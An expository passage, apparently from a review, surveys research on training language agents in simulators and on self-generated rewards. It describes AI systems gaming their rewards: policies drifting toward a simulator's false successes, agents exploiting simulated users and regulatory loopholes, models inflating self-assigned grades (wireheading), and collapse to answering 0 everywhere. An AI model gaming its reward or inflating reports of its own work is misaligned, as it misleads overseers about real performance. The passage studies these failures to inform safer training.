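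This combination of a correct message and a wrong state is the most dangerous error for training. In cases with at least three changes where the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still produced the right message 50% to 64% of the time. In the folder example, the simulator would correctly print nothing after a move but fail to record that the move had overwritten a file. The agent would see nothing unusual until a later listing showed a file that should no longer exist.

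These figures probably understate how useful the simulators are. A single wrong timestamp counts as a complete failure, newer models have since outperformed the seven tested, and longer reasoning would help with tracing code. But the test is easier than real simulation in one respect, because every case supplies the current state, while a simulator in a long rollout usually has to work it out from the history.

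### Training in a simulated shop

A simulator's one-step accuracy doesn't show what a policy will learn from the simulator's errors. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen et al., 2026) tests this on WebShop, an online-shopping benchmark. Each task describes an item, and the agent has 15 actions to find a suitable product, select every requested option and buy it. The agent and the simulator are both versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The simulator predicts each page and whether the purchase met every requirement, and the second prediction serves as the reward. The simulator's weights stay fixed throughout the experiment.

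The researchers trained policies with GRPO on different mixtures of simulated and real feedback, where "real" means the benchmark's own software. They tested every policy in the real environment on 200 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each policy met every requirement.

| Training | After 90 updates | After 120 | After 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 66.0 | 65.0 | 63.5 |
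| Simulated only | 41.5 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| 75 real updates, then simulated | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 |
| 75 simulated updates, then real | 59.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Random half real throughout | 53.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| 30 real updates, then a falling share of real | 57.5 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| 30 real updates, then a rising share of real | 62.5 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| 30 real updates, then a random half real | 59.5 | 52.5 | 68.5 |

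After 120 updates, the policy trained only in the simulator was 13.5 points behind the one trained only in the real environment. To find out why, Mao and colleagues ran the simulator-trained policy from three stages of training on the same 128 tasks, eight times each. They then replayed its actions in the real environment to identify false successes, which the simulator had wrongly accepted, and false failures, which it had wrongly rejected.

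| Updates in the simulator | False successes per 1,024 rollouts | False failures per 1,024 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37 | 8 |
| 60 | 118 | 11 |
| 75 | 131 | 12 |

Over 45 updates, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 4.4% to 14.0%. The simulator and the tasks stayed the same, but the policy moved towards attempts that the simulator wrongly accepted. An accuracy figure from the start of training would have been badly out of date by then.

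Some of the rise may simply come from the policy completing more purchases, which gives the simulator more chances to accept a bad one. But correcting the rewards also changed what the policy learned. In one experiment, the researchers continued training from the 75-update policy and corrected the rewards for a random half of the groups. The result was 45.0% with no correction, 52.5% with false failures corrected, 60.5% with false successes corrected, and 55.0% with both corrected. In these runs the simulator also read the real history of pages before each prediction, which alone seems to have lowered the results. There's no obvious reason why correcting both types of error should work less well than correcting only false successes, so the gap between those two results is a fair indication of how much chance affects a single run.

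The same caution applies to the mixed schedules. All three that began with 30 real updates finished above both pure methods, and each used the real environment for only 60% of its groups. But each result comes from one training run. The best of them rose from 52.5% to 68.5% in its last 30 updates, so an experiment that stopped at 120 updates would have ranked it second from last. Its lead over the best real-only result, 66.0%, is five tasks out of 200. Mixing works about as well as real training and uses the real environment less, which is useful, but it is still uncertain whether mixing works better.

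Simulated training remained useful despite the false successes. The simulator-only policy fell from 48.5% to 41.5% between updates 60 and 90, but then recovered to 56.5%. Most of the simulator's judgments were still correct, and the policy kept learning from them.

### How one wrong label changes a whole group

GRPO scores each attempt against the others at the same task, so a wrong reward for one attempt also affects attempts that the simulator judged correctly. One WebShop task asked for a 3.5-ounce product for meat or seafood, priced under $20. The simulator predicted success in seven of eight attempts. In one of those seven, the agent had bought a children's protein shake, which the simulated page listed at $100.

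With the simulator's labels, the average reward is 7/8 and the standard deviation 0.331. With the shake correctly marked as a failure, they are 6/8 and 0.433. GRPO's formula then gives each attempt the following score, called its advantage:

| Attempt | Advantage with the wrong label | Advantage with the right label |
|---|---|---|
| The protein shake | +0.38 | −1.73 |
| The attempt that the simulator rejected | −2.65 | −1.73 |
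| Each of the six real successes | +0.38 | +0.58 |

The wrong label made training encourage the shake as strongly as a correct purchase. It also made training encourage the correct purchases too weakly and discourage the other failure too strongly. Mao and colleagues weight each attempt by its number of actions, so their figures differ slightly. In their calculation, correcting the label moves the shake's advantage from +0.24 to −1.64 and changes the eight advantages by 0.82 on average.

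A group with eight wrong labels can do less damage than a group with one. In another task, for a pair of shorts, the simulator predicted eight successes and the real environment returned eight failures. The rewards are identical within either set of labels, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, including anything false.

Such harmless cases were rare. Across nine policies, 434 of the 1,152 groups contained at least one wrong label, and in 422 of them the errors changed the advantages. The errors were also concentrated in fewer groups than chance would predict. For the simulator-trained policy after 75 updates, independent errors at a rate of 14% would have appeared in about 90 of the 128 groups, but only 56 had any. This suggests that the simulator makes systematic errors on particular tasks, which averaging repeated predictions doesn't remove.

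Checking simulated attempts against the real environment costs time, so it matters which groups to check. The obvious choice is the groups whose labels are likeliest to be wrong. Mao and colleagues instead estimate how much a check would change the advantages:

1. A simple classifier, which looks only at the words in each simulated attempt, estimates the probability that the same actions would really succeed.
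2. From these probabilities, a program draws 128 possible sets of true labels for the group.
3. For each set, it computes how far the advantages would move from their current values.
4. Out of every 16 groups, the four with the largest average movement go to the real environment for checking.

This rule ranks a mixed group with one doubtful label well above a group whose eight successes are all probably false, because correcting all eight labels would leave the advantages at zero.

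Starting from the policy with 75 simulated updates, this rule reached 61.0% after 45 more, compared with 59.5% for checking the most likely errors and 53.5% for checking groups at random. Training from scratch gave smaller differences, but they held over three runs, with averages of 63.7% for the rule, 60.7% for the most likely errors and 61.2% for random checking. When the budget allowed only two checks out of 16, random checking did better than the rule, by 62.0% to 59.5%. The researchers also planned a comparison in advance, using a related training method and a further 500 tasks. There the rule led random checking by only two points, which could easily be chance.

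After 120 updates from scratch, the policies trained with these checks also had fewer false successes, at 65 per 1,024 rollouts compared with 111 for random checks. So when a quarter of the rewards came from the real environment, the choice of which quarter strongly affected how far the policy drifted towards the simulator's mistakes.

False failures can outnumber false successes. In ALFWorld, the benchmark of household tasks, Mao and colleagues counted 97 false failures and 45 false successes in one sample of rollouts. A simulator that is too strict can waste good attempts by marking them as failures, but a policy can't exploit those errors to raise its score.

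### Simulated users and simulated regulators

A policy can exploit a simulator even when the reward is accurate. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and change records in a working database. The reward comes from comparing the final database with the correct one, so a convincing conversation earns no reward by itself. But the agent might find phrases that reliably get an extra hint or an easy answer from that particular simulated user.

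To test for this, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user. They set the user's temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, to 0.1 in one run, so that the user answered almost the same way every time, and to 1.0 in the other. The predictable user led to higher rewards, and sooner. The researchers then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 as the user. On retail tasks, the agent trained with the predictable user peaked at around 600 to 700 training steps and then got sharply worse, while its score with the DeepSeek user stayed high. The agent trained with the more varied user held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the other.

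Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking. The results clearly show that the agent became too specialised, but the evidence for exploitation is indirect. It consists of reward and test curves, not examples of phrases that worked only on DeepSeek, and ordinary overfitting to one speaker's style would produce similar curves. Either explanation is a reason to test the policy with a different simulator from the one used in training, because the training reward did not reveal the decline.

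Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, looked for plans that exploited the simulator and found none. They built 72 simulated institutions, each with written regulations and a scoring rule. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters wrote a plan. Gemini-3-flash matched the plan to a hidden list of possible actions, worked out their effects from a written description and computed the score. Reinforcement learning produced plans that followed the wording of the regulations but defeated their purpose. Such plans might have exploited the regulations or only quirks in Gemini's simulation.

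Liu and colleagues collected 441 pairs of plans. Both plans in a pair answered the same prompt, but only one had earned points. They showed the policy model each pair in both orders and asked which plan would score higher. The model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy was 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when that plan came second, so it tended to pick whichever plan came first. The researchers take this as evidence that the plans don't merely exploit the simulator's preferences.

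The check is evidence against one explanation, that the policy could predict which plans would do well in the simulator and wrote its plans accordingly. It is weaker evidence against exploitation in general, because training can produce exploitation without any foresight by the policy. If plans with a certain phrase score well by mistake, training makes the phrase more common, whether or not the model could pick out the better plan when asked. The WebShop result could also occur without foresight.

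Two other findings are more persuasive. For 32 of the institutions, Liu and colleagues took a real regulation and removed the amendments that later closed its loopholes. About 91% of the strategies found by reinforcement learning matched a loophole that one of those amendments had closed. Strategies that only exploited a quirk of Gemini's would be unlikely to match real loopholes so often. Gemini also did the matching, but human annotators agreed with it on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Human annotators also accepted 90% of the simulator's readings of the plans, so some strategies may have exploited its errors, but probably not enough to explain the results.

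### Which errors better training can remove

*EnvSimBench* shows that a small amount of training can remove many errors. After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, a small model beat every large model in the test on tool calls that changed a single field. The prompt contained the information needed for a correct prediction, and the model only had to learn to use it.

Some errors can't be removed by any amount of training. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these fundamental errors from technical ones that developers could fix. Its clearest example is predicting how long a program will run. Suppose a predictor could always tell whether a program will eventually finish. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what is predicted, running forever if the prediction is "it will finish" and stopping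 if the prediction is "it will not". Either prediction would be wrong. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

One can find out whether a program finishes within a time limit by running it until the limit. For some programs, no method is much faster than this, so a simulator that answers quickly must sometimes be wrong. Most commands that a tidying agent types have predictable running times. Moving three files, for example, takes a fraction of a second. When the running time is in doubt, the harness can stop the real command after a minute, so a wrong prediction wastes only a minute.

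Randomness also limits what a simulator can predict, but a policy can still learn from one that gets the probabilities right. If an upload succeeds 70% of the time, no simulator can reliably predict the next result. A simulator that always predicts the most likely result will never show a failed upload, so a policy trained in it won't practise recovering from failure. If the simulator instead predicts success in 70% of rollouts and failure in the other 30%, it will still often be wrong about a particular upload, but the policy will encounter failures as often as it would in the real environment. Designers can train such a simulator if they score the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, rather than whether each prediction matches the actual result.

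Other errors come from missing information. All seven models in *EnvSimBench* got the timestamp wrong in the password example because it depended on a clock they couldn't access. A simulator also lacks information about settings on a particular machine that nobody described to it, and about software updates released after its training. More training on old data doesn't fix these errors, but an agent can read the clock or print the settings before it relies on a prediction. Imgrund and colleagues expect that some details will always be missing, which seems right for any simulator much simpler than the machine it imitates.

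An error that almost never comes up in ordinary use can still matter if someone looks for it. Imgrund and colleagues showed that when agents use world models to check actions before running them, attackers can make the models mispredict.

### Agents that search against their own evaluator

Some alignment researchers draw a stronger conclusion from all this. They argue that designers shouldn't build an agent whose aim is to find the plan that a fixed evaluator rates highest, whether the evaluator is a simulator, a simulated human or a written formula. The argument runs as follows:

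1. The evaluator is imperfect, so it overrates some plans.
2. The range of possible plans is vast. It includes plans whose descriptions would mislead the evaluator, for example by persuading a simulated human to give a high mark.
3. Some of these plans will get higher ratings than any plan that is really good.
4. An agent that searches thoroughly for the highest rating will therefore choose one of them, and a more capable agent will find it sooner.

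The only solution within this design is an evaluator that no input can fool, and these researchers doubt that anyone will build one. They attribute the problem to the design, not to alignment in general. A person who wants a million dollars could plan to become convinced that they have it. Most people wouldn't carry out that plan, because they want the money and judge plans only as a means of getting it. The agent in this design wants the high rating itself.

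One reply is that designers face competition as well as safety concerns. If one developer gives up on finding the highest-rated plan and another doesn't, the second developer's agent may outcompete the first's. Defenders of the argument answer that the second agent wastes effort, because it must keep strengthening its evaluator against its own search. This answer is plausible for a search over all possible plans, but less convincing for the modest searches that people actually run, in which a planner compares twenty paths and nobody has strengthened the evaluator.

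Another reply is that present language models mostly don't plan in this way. They produce the next action from a learned policy, with no separate module that ranks plans, so there may be no search for an evaluator's flaws. The WebShop experiment weakens this reply. The shopping agent had no planner and didn't compare scores before acting, yet its false successes still rose. The training algorithm did the searching instead, by trying eight attempts at a time and reinforcing those that the simulator accepted.

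Critics can also argue that the third step doesn't always hold in practice, because an agent with a limited search may not find a misleading plan. In the example of equally worthless plans, the overestimate more than doubles between 10 and 1,000 plans, but it stays bounded for any given number. Quantilizers limit their search for this reason. However, the bounded figure depends on the errors following a normal distribution. If the evaluator wrongly gives one plan in 1,000 a score of 50, a search over ten plans finds such a plan about 1% of the time, and a search over 1,000 finds one 63% of the time.

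The argument is therefore strongest when an agent searches thoroughly against an evaluator that nobody corrects. In the million-dollar example, a person who is wrong about their bank balance will eventually be corrected when a payment is refused. An agent whose simulator also supplies its reward gets no such correction until someone runs its plans outside the simulator, as Mao and colleagues did for a quarter of their groups.

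## Training on one's own scores

In the WebShop experiment, the model that judged purchases had its own weights, which stayed fixed while the policy learned. In self-grading, the policy scores its own output, and that score is its reward or determines it, so training changes the judge along with the policy. If the tidying model finishes its work and then gives it a mark between 0 and 1, and that mark is the reward, training can raise the mark without improving the tidying.

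### A mark the model writes itself

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) describes this case as a self-grading decision process. Each action pairs a response *y* with a grade *g* between 0 and 1. The intended reward is the true quality of the response, but the implemented reward is *g*.

They analyse it with a lemma about any POMDP in which the reward depends only on what the agent observes. The lemma has three assumptions:

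1. Some action *w* brings an expected reward of 1, the maximum, whatever the true state is.
2. Actions that affect the reward only by doing the task bring an expected reward of at most *r*, which is less than 1.
3. The agent can take *w* in every state.

The proof compares two returns. An agent that always takes *w* gets 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can do better. An agent that works honestly for one step, and then does whatever pays best, gets at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

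$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r$$

With γ = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, taking *w* is worth 10 and the honest step is worth at most 9.8. The gap is the same for every γ, so a more far-sighted agent has just as much reason to take *w*.

In the self-grading process, *w* is any response with a grade of 1, whether nonsense or excellent work, because the reward does not depend on the response's quality. The lemma therefore predicts inflated grades, but not that the model will stop doing the task. Africa and Ting call the inflation wireheading. It is a form of input tampering, because the rule that turns grades into rewards stays the same but receives a false grade.

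To test the prediction, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were trained on three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, deciding whether a film review is positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence. In some runs, the reward came from an outside score. In others, the model also graded its own answers, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the remaining runs, the model's grade was the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

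When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under outside grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. Llama's average grade for itself exceeded its average accuracy by 0.92 when the grades determined its reward and by 0.55 when they didn't. The prompts were identical, so tying the reward to the grades accounts for the extra 0.37.

The remaining 0.55 is harder to interpret because Africa and Ting measured accuracy on summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words shared with a reference summary. A good summary that uses different words gets a low score, so some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the measure. ROUGE can't explain the fall from 0.20 to 0.05, though, because both figures use it.

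On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was only about 0.20 when grades counted and close to zero or negative when they didn't. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right, which is consistent with the lemma because the lemma doesn't cover the quality of the work. The models tested were small and had a very simple way to cheat. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they carry no reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

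### Confidence and majority vote

Many methods compute the reward from the model's probabilities, or from how much its attempts agree, rather than from a written grade. These methods are appealing because they don't need correct answers, which are expensive to collect and may not exist for problems that people can't solve.

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) reward a measure of confidence called self-certainty. For an output *o* of |*o*| tokens in answer to a question *q*, it is

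$$\frac{1}{|o|} \sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

Here *p* is the model's distribution for the next token, *U* gives every token the same probability, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The reward is high when the model strongly favours a few tokens at each step. With a two-token vocabulary, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.02, and 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51.

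Majority voting instead samples *N* attempts at one question and rewards those that give the most common answer:

$$r(y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i \text{ gives the most common answer among } y_1, \dots, y_N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A model can be trained on its own scores by rewarding either its most frequent answers or its confident ones. Under the first method, if five of eight attempts give the answer 12 and three give 15, the five get a reward of 1, even if 15 is correct. Both methods assume that the answers they reward tend to be right.

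### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove what repeated majority voting does to a single question. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty, which is β times the divergence between the new policy and the previous one. Let *p* be the total probability of the attempts that give the majority answer. If training fully optimised this objective for one vote, the new probability would be

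$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

Each vote multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *e* to the power 1/β. Suppose β = 1, so the multiplier is 2.72. The model answers 12 with probability 0.40, 15 (which is correct) with probability 0.35, and something else with probability 0.25.

| Votes so far | Probability of 12 | Probability of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
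| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. The probability of that answer then converges to 1. The attempts that give that answer keep their initial relative probabilities. Real training takes only a partial step after each vote, so it sharpens more slowly than in the table.

Sharpening helps if the model's most common initial answer is right. Had 12 been correct, accuracy on this question would have risen from 40% to 93% in three votes. The model would only have learned to give that answer more often, without learning a new one. He et al. extend the analysis to confidence rewards, which also amplify the answers the model already tends to give.

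Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence in its answers. On 22 problems, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### Rise and fall

He and colleagues then trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with correct answers. On three sets of competition problems, training with majority votes at first worked as well as training with correct answers, or better. Later, the voting reward kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

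They tried five such rewards and tuned the main training settings for each. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. The failures took different forms:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole output produced very short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an output of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens only 0.00003.
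- Rewarding low average uncertainty per token produced repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.
- Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly.

The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the model. He and colleagues defined collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of rewards matched those based on the correct answers. With one aggressive group of settings, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. Changing the batch size or the number of attempts changed when the models collapsed, but their order stayed roughly the same. The researchers therefore attribute the timing to how well a model's initial confidence matches correctness.

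Collapse also depended on the number of training problems, occurring within 600 steps with 512 or more but not with 32 or 128. In an extreme test, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the wrong answers unanimous, but scores on other problems improved.

This result shows that sharpening can happen without collapse, since on the small training sets it ran almost to completion without damaging the model's performance elsewhere. He et al. suggest that training on a small set taught the model isolated facts about a few problems, whereas training on a large set changed its general behaviour.

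### Answering 0 to everything

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using majority votes among its own answers as the reward. Its performance improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, its attempts were converging on the answer 0 regardless of the question.

One question was how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 in all the other attempts, so the reward was 1. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, the model derived the right formula and again answered 0.

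The sharpening theorem doesn't apply to this failure, because it assumes that each question keeps its initial majority answer. Here the majority changed to a single answer that earns the reward on every question. The collapse is also hard to escape, because GRPO provides no learning signal when all attempts in a group get the same reward.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Its alternative also rewards consistent reasoning. At each intermediate step of an attempt, it checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to that attempt's final answer than to the answers its other attempts reached. After training with this reward, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 51.8% after training with correct answers.

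In the sucrose example, this check could penalise an attempt whose reasoning leads to 68.4 but whose answer is 0, as long as another attempt still answers 68.4. If every attempt answers 0, the check has no different answer to compare against, and they all get full marks. The check therefore relies on the method's bonus for less predictable reasoning, which is meant to keep the attempts varied.

Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting remained effective only for a Qwen model with extra mathematical training, while self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. Voting worked better for Llama3.2-3B when they first trained it on worked solutions that included the reasoning, but not when they used only the final solutions to the same problems. Much of the outcome therefore depended on the model's training before it received any self-generated rewards.

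### Success without outside rewards

Zhao and colleagues had more success with self-certainty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with each of three rewards, keeping all other settings the same. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, and the other two test programming.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
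|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor, a method by Zhao and colleagues, came within four points of training with correct answers in mathematics and did clearly better in programming. Zhao and colleagues think this is because self-certainty, the reward Intuitor uses, depends on the whole chain of reasoning, whereas the other rewards depend only on the final answer. The model also began to reason in words before writing code.

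Some gains of this kind reflect ability that the model already had but didn't show. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. It started so low because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and learning to answer in a usable form may account for much of the increase.

Zhao and colleagues also compared two judges, one that shared the policy's weights as they changed and one that was a frozen copy of the original model. Around step 100, the policy learned to exploit the frozen judge by adding an already solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised the confidence score. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen with the judge that shared the policy's weights.

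A separate judge isn't automatically safer, especially if it stays fixed while the policy learns to exploit its weaknesses. A judge that changes with the policy isn't reliably safe either. When Rahman and colleagues also computed self-certainty from the current policy, their mathematics-trained Qwen model collapsed after about 200 steps.

### How wrong votes can still help

Training with majority votes can improve a model's performance on questions it never trained on, which is puzzling if a vote only returns the answer the model already gives most often. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes and tested it on 134 hard, held-out mathematics problems. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

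Their explanation is that each training update combines a whole batch of questions. It adds up the gradients, which are the changes computed from each question, and applies the total to the shared weights. In the models they measured, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch, the combined update raised the expected true reward on 82% of the 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong.

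Wrong votes matter, then, to the extent that their errors point the same way. For *B* gradients of length 1 with average pairwise alignment ρ, the length of the sum is

$$\sqrt{B\,\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big)}$$

Training on more questions reduces the relative effect of wrong majority votes much less when their errors point in similar directions. On questions where the model's majority vote was right, gradients from correct labels had an average pairwise cosine similarity of about 0.022. At that similarity, 256 gradients of length 1 would add up to a length of 41. Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong and each adds an error of length 1. If the errors are unrelated, all 77 add up to a length of only about 9, or 21% of the useful signal's length. With 10,000 questions, this falls to 4%. But if the errors have an average pairwise similarity of 0.04, their total equals 43% of the useful signal's length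 with 256 questions and 41% with 10,000.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A cosine of 1 means a reward moves the model in the same direction as correct labels would, and a negative cosine means it moves the model partly in the opposite direction. The cosines are estimates, so they can slightly exceed 1.

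| Reward | Responses labelled wrongly | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, with about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, with about 20% flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, with about 30% flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | Not applicable | 0.97 |
| Response length alone | Not applicable | −0.42 |

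Wrong labels were very damaging when they followed a rule, but the same number of random wrong labels was harmless. In initial measurements on five models, the expected majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the correct update, within the margin of error.

A good direction at each step didn't produce an equally good model. On MATH500, 20 steps of training raised the share of problems with a correct majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with correct labels. Doubling the batch size didn't close an earlier gap between the two methods. The errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, which could matter much more over hundreds of steps than over 20.

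This account fits the collapse to 0, because a model that always answers 0 makes the same error on every question. It fits the small-data results less well. Wilson and colleagues expect problems when a model trains repeatedly on the same questions until errors on them accumulate. He and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on 32 questions, and the errors became fixed on those questions without harming performance elsewhere.

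### When checking is easier than solving

A model's judgment of its own work can also contain information missing from the answer it is most likely to give, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. In the puzzle Countdown, for example, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 takes some trial and error, but checking that 3 × 7 + 5 = 26 takes one line of arithmetic.

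He and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on 4,000 such puzzles. Each model wrote a solution, then received a separate prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and its verdict became the reward. Rewarding these verdicts worked much better than rewarding confidence. At around step 200, the models' verdicts became less accurate as training exploited their weaknesses. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of puzzles solved kept rising.

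The ability to follow instructions made a large difference. An instruction-trained version of the smaller model started above 60% and rose above 80% with either of two checking prompts. The version without instruction training improved with only one of them.

He and colleagues group this method with external rewards, such as running a program or checking a formal proof. That label could mislead, because the verdict still comes from the model's own weights. The method's advantage comes from tasks where a model can check a solution well even if it is poor at finding one. Tidying the folder is less suited to this. A model that fails to predict that a move will overwrite the old invoice will probably also miss the loss when it scores its work, unless it compares folder listings from before and after the move.

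### One model in every role

*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) analyses these loops in general terms. A generator produces attempts, a verifier scores them, and an updater changes the model. In the extreme case, one model fills all three roles. It solves a task, criticises the solution and proposes training examples from which an ordinary optimiser computes the new weights.

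Let *g*\* be the direction that would most increase the model's true ability. Chojecki writes the actual update as ρ*g*\* plus noise from the generator, noise from the verifier and a systematic bias. The number ρ, a different quantity from Wilson's, measures how well the model's scores match true quality. If the bias is negligible and the two kinds of noise are unrelated, the model improves on average whenever

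$$\rho > \frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2 + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}_G} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}_V}\right)$$

Here η is the step size, and *L* is an upper limit on how sharply the true ability curves as the weights change. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, for the generator (G) and the verifier (V).

Suppose ρ = 0.8, η*L* = 0.1 and both ratios are 0.1. The right-hand side is 0.05 × (0.64 + 10 + 10) = 1.03, so the condition fails. If a better verifier raises its ratio to 1, the right-hand side falls to 0.58 and the condition holds. Chojecki concludes that designers whose training has stalled should usually strengthen the verifier, for example with a program that runs the code or with several independent judges. When the only verifier is the model judging its own answers, the verifier is as noisy as the generator. Chojecki calls this problem the Hallucination Barrier.

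A model that fails the barrier condition may still improve, because the condition is sufficient for improvement but not necessary. Taking smaller steps can also satisfy the condition. In the example, halving η lowers the right-hand side to 0.52 with no change to the verifier.

A more serious problem, which the assumptions hide, is that a model has the same blind spots when it judges its work as when it produces it. Its errors as verifier are therefore probably related to its errors as generator, and the bias may be large. Chojecki acknowledges the danger of self-confirmation, but the inequality doesn't account for it. Smaller steps and larger batches reduce noise, but they don't correct a bias that recurs at every step.

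Chojecki shows that if the verifier gives every output the same score, the expected update is zero. So once a self-grading model gives every output a 1, it receives perfect reward but stops learning from it.

### Judging one's own moves

*S³Gym* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance Seed and its partners, measures how well models judge their actions in seven text-based games. With every move, the model predicts the move's score. The game computes the real score, but the model isn't shown it. Across seven models and 116,117 moves, the researchers measured how often the models correctly predicted whether a move would earn points. They counted a judgment as overconfident if the model predicted points for a move that earned none.

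| Game | Agreement | Overconfident judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Plants-vs-Zombies | 88.1% | 3.2% |
| Snake | 87.9% | 11.0% |
| Tetris | 84.6% | 15.1% |
| Nullify, an arithmetic game | 82.7% | 17.0% |
| Minesweeper | 82.0% | 6.2% |
| Trust Evolution | 66.5% | 29.1% |
| Chess | 49.6% | 36.5% |

The high figures are partly due to the many moves that earn no points, since a model can match the game's score on those by always predicting zero. Judgments were least reliable when points depended on an opponent's hidden strategy or on the exact positions of many pieces.

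More accurate judgment didn't lead to more improvement. The models played practice games and kept the experience in their prompts, as a full history or a summary. The correlation between the accuracy of their judgments and their next gain in score was −0.01. Each test of progress used only three games, so chance could have hidden a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

In a separate experiment, the researchers repeatedly trained Qwen3-8B on its own practice games. They kept the moves the model had scored highly and removed or corrected those it had scored low. In Trust Evolution, its test score rose from 0 to as high as 30 and was above zero at 18 of 19 checkpoints. In Plants-vs-Zombies, the score fell from 23 to 6 after the first update and stayed there. Its scores in three other games did not improve.

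These results are the reverse of the pattern in the table, where the models judged Plants-vs-Zombies best and Trust Evolution second worst. The comparison is loose because the table's figures come from other models. The practice games also had easier rules than the tests, which could explain the fall in Plants-vs-Zombies performance even if the model had judged every move correctly. The experiment had no parallel run trained on the games' real scores, which would have shown how much of the damage came from self-judging.

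## When an agent has reason to tamper with its reward

A model that scores itself can tamper with its reward in a single step. Other agents would have to edit a script, mislead a sensor or influence the person who gives feedback. Whether they would benefit depends on how their rewards are produced. A causal diagram can sometimes show, before training, that an agent would gain nothing by tampering.

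### Paths from decisions to rewards

A causal influence diagram is a picture of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

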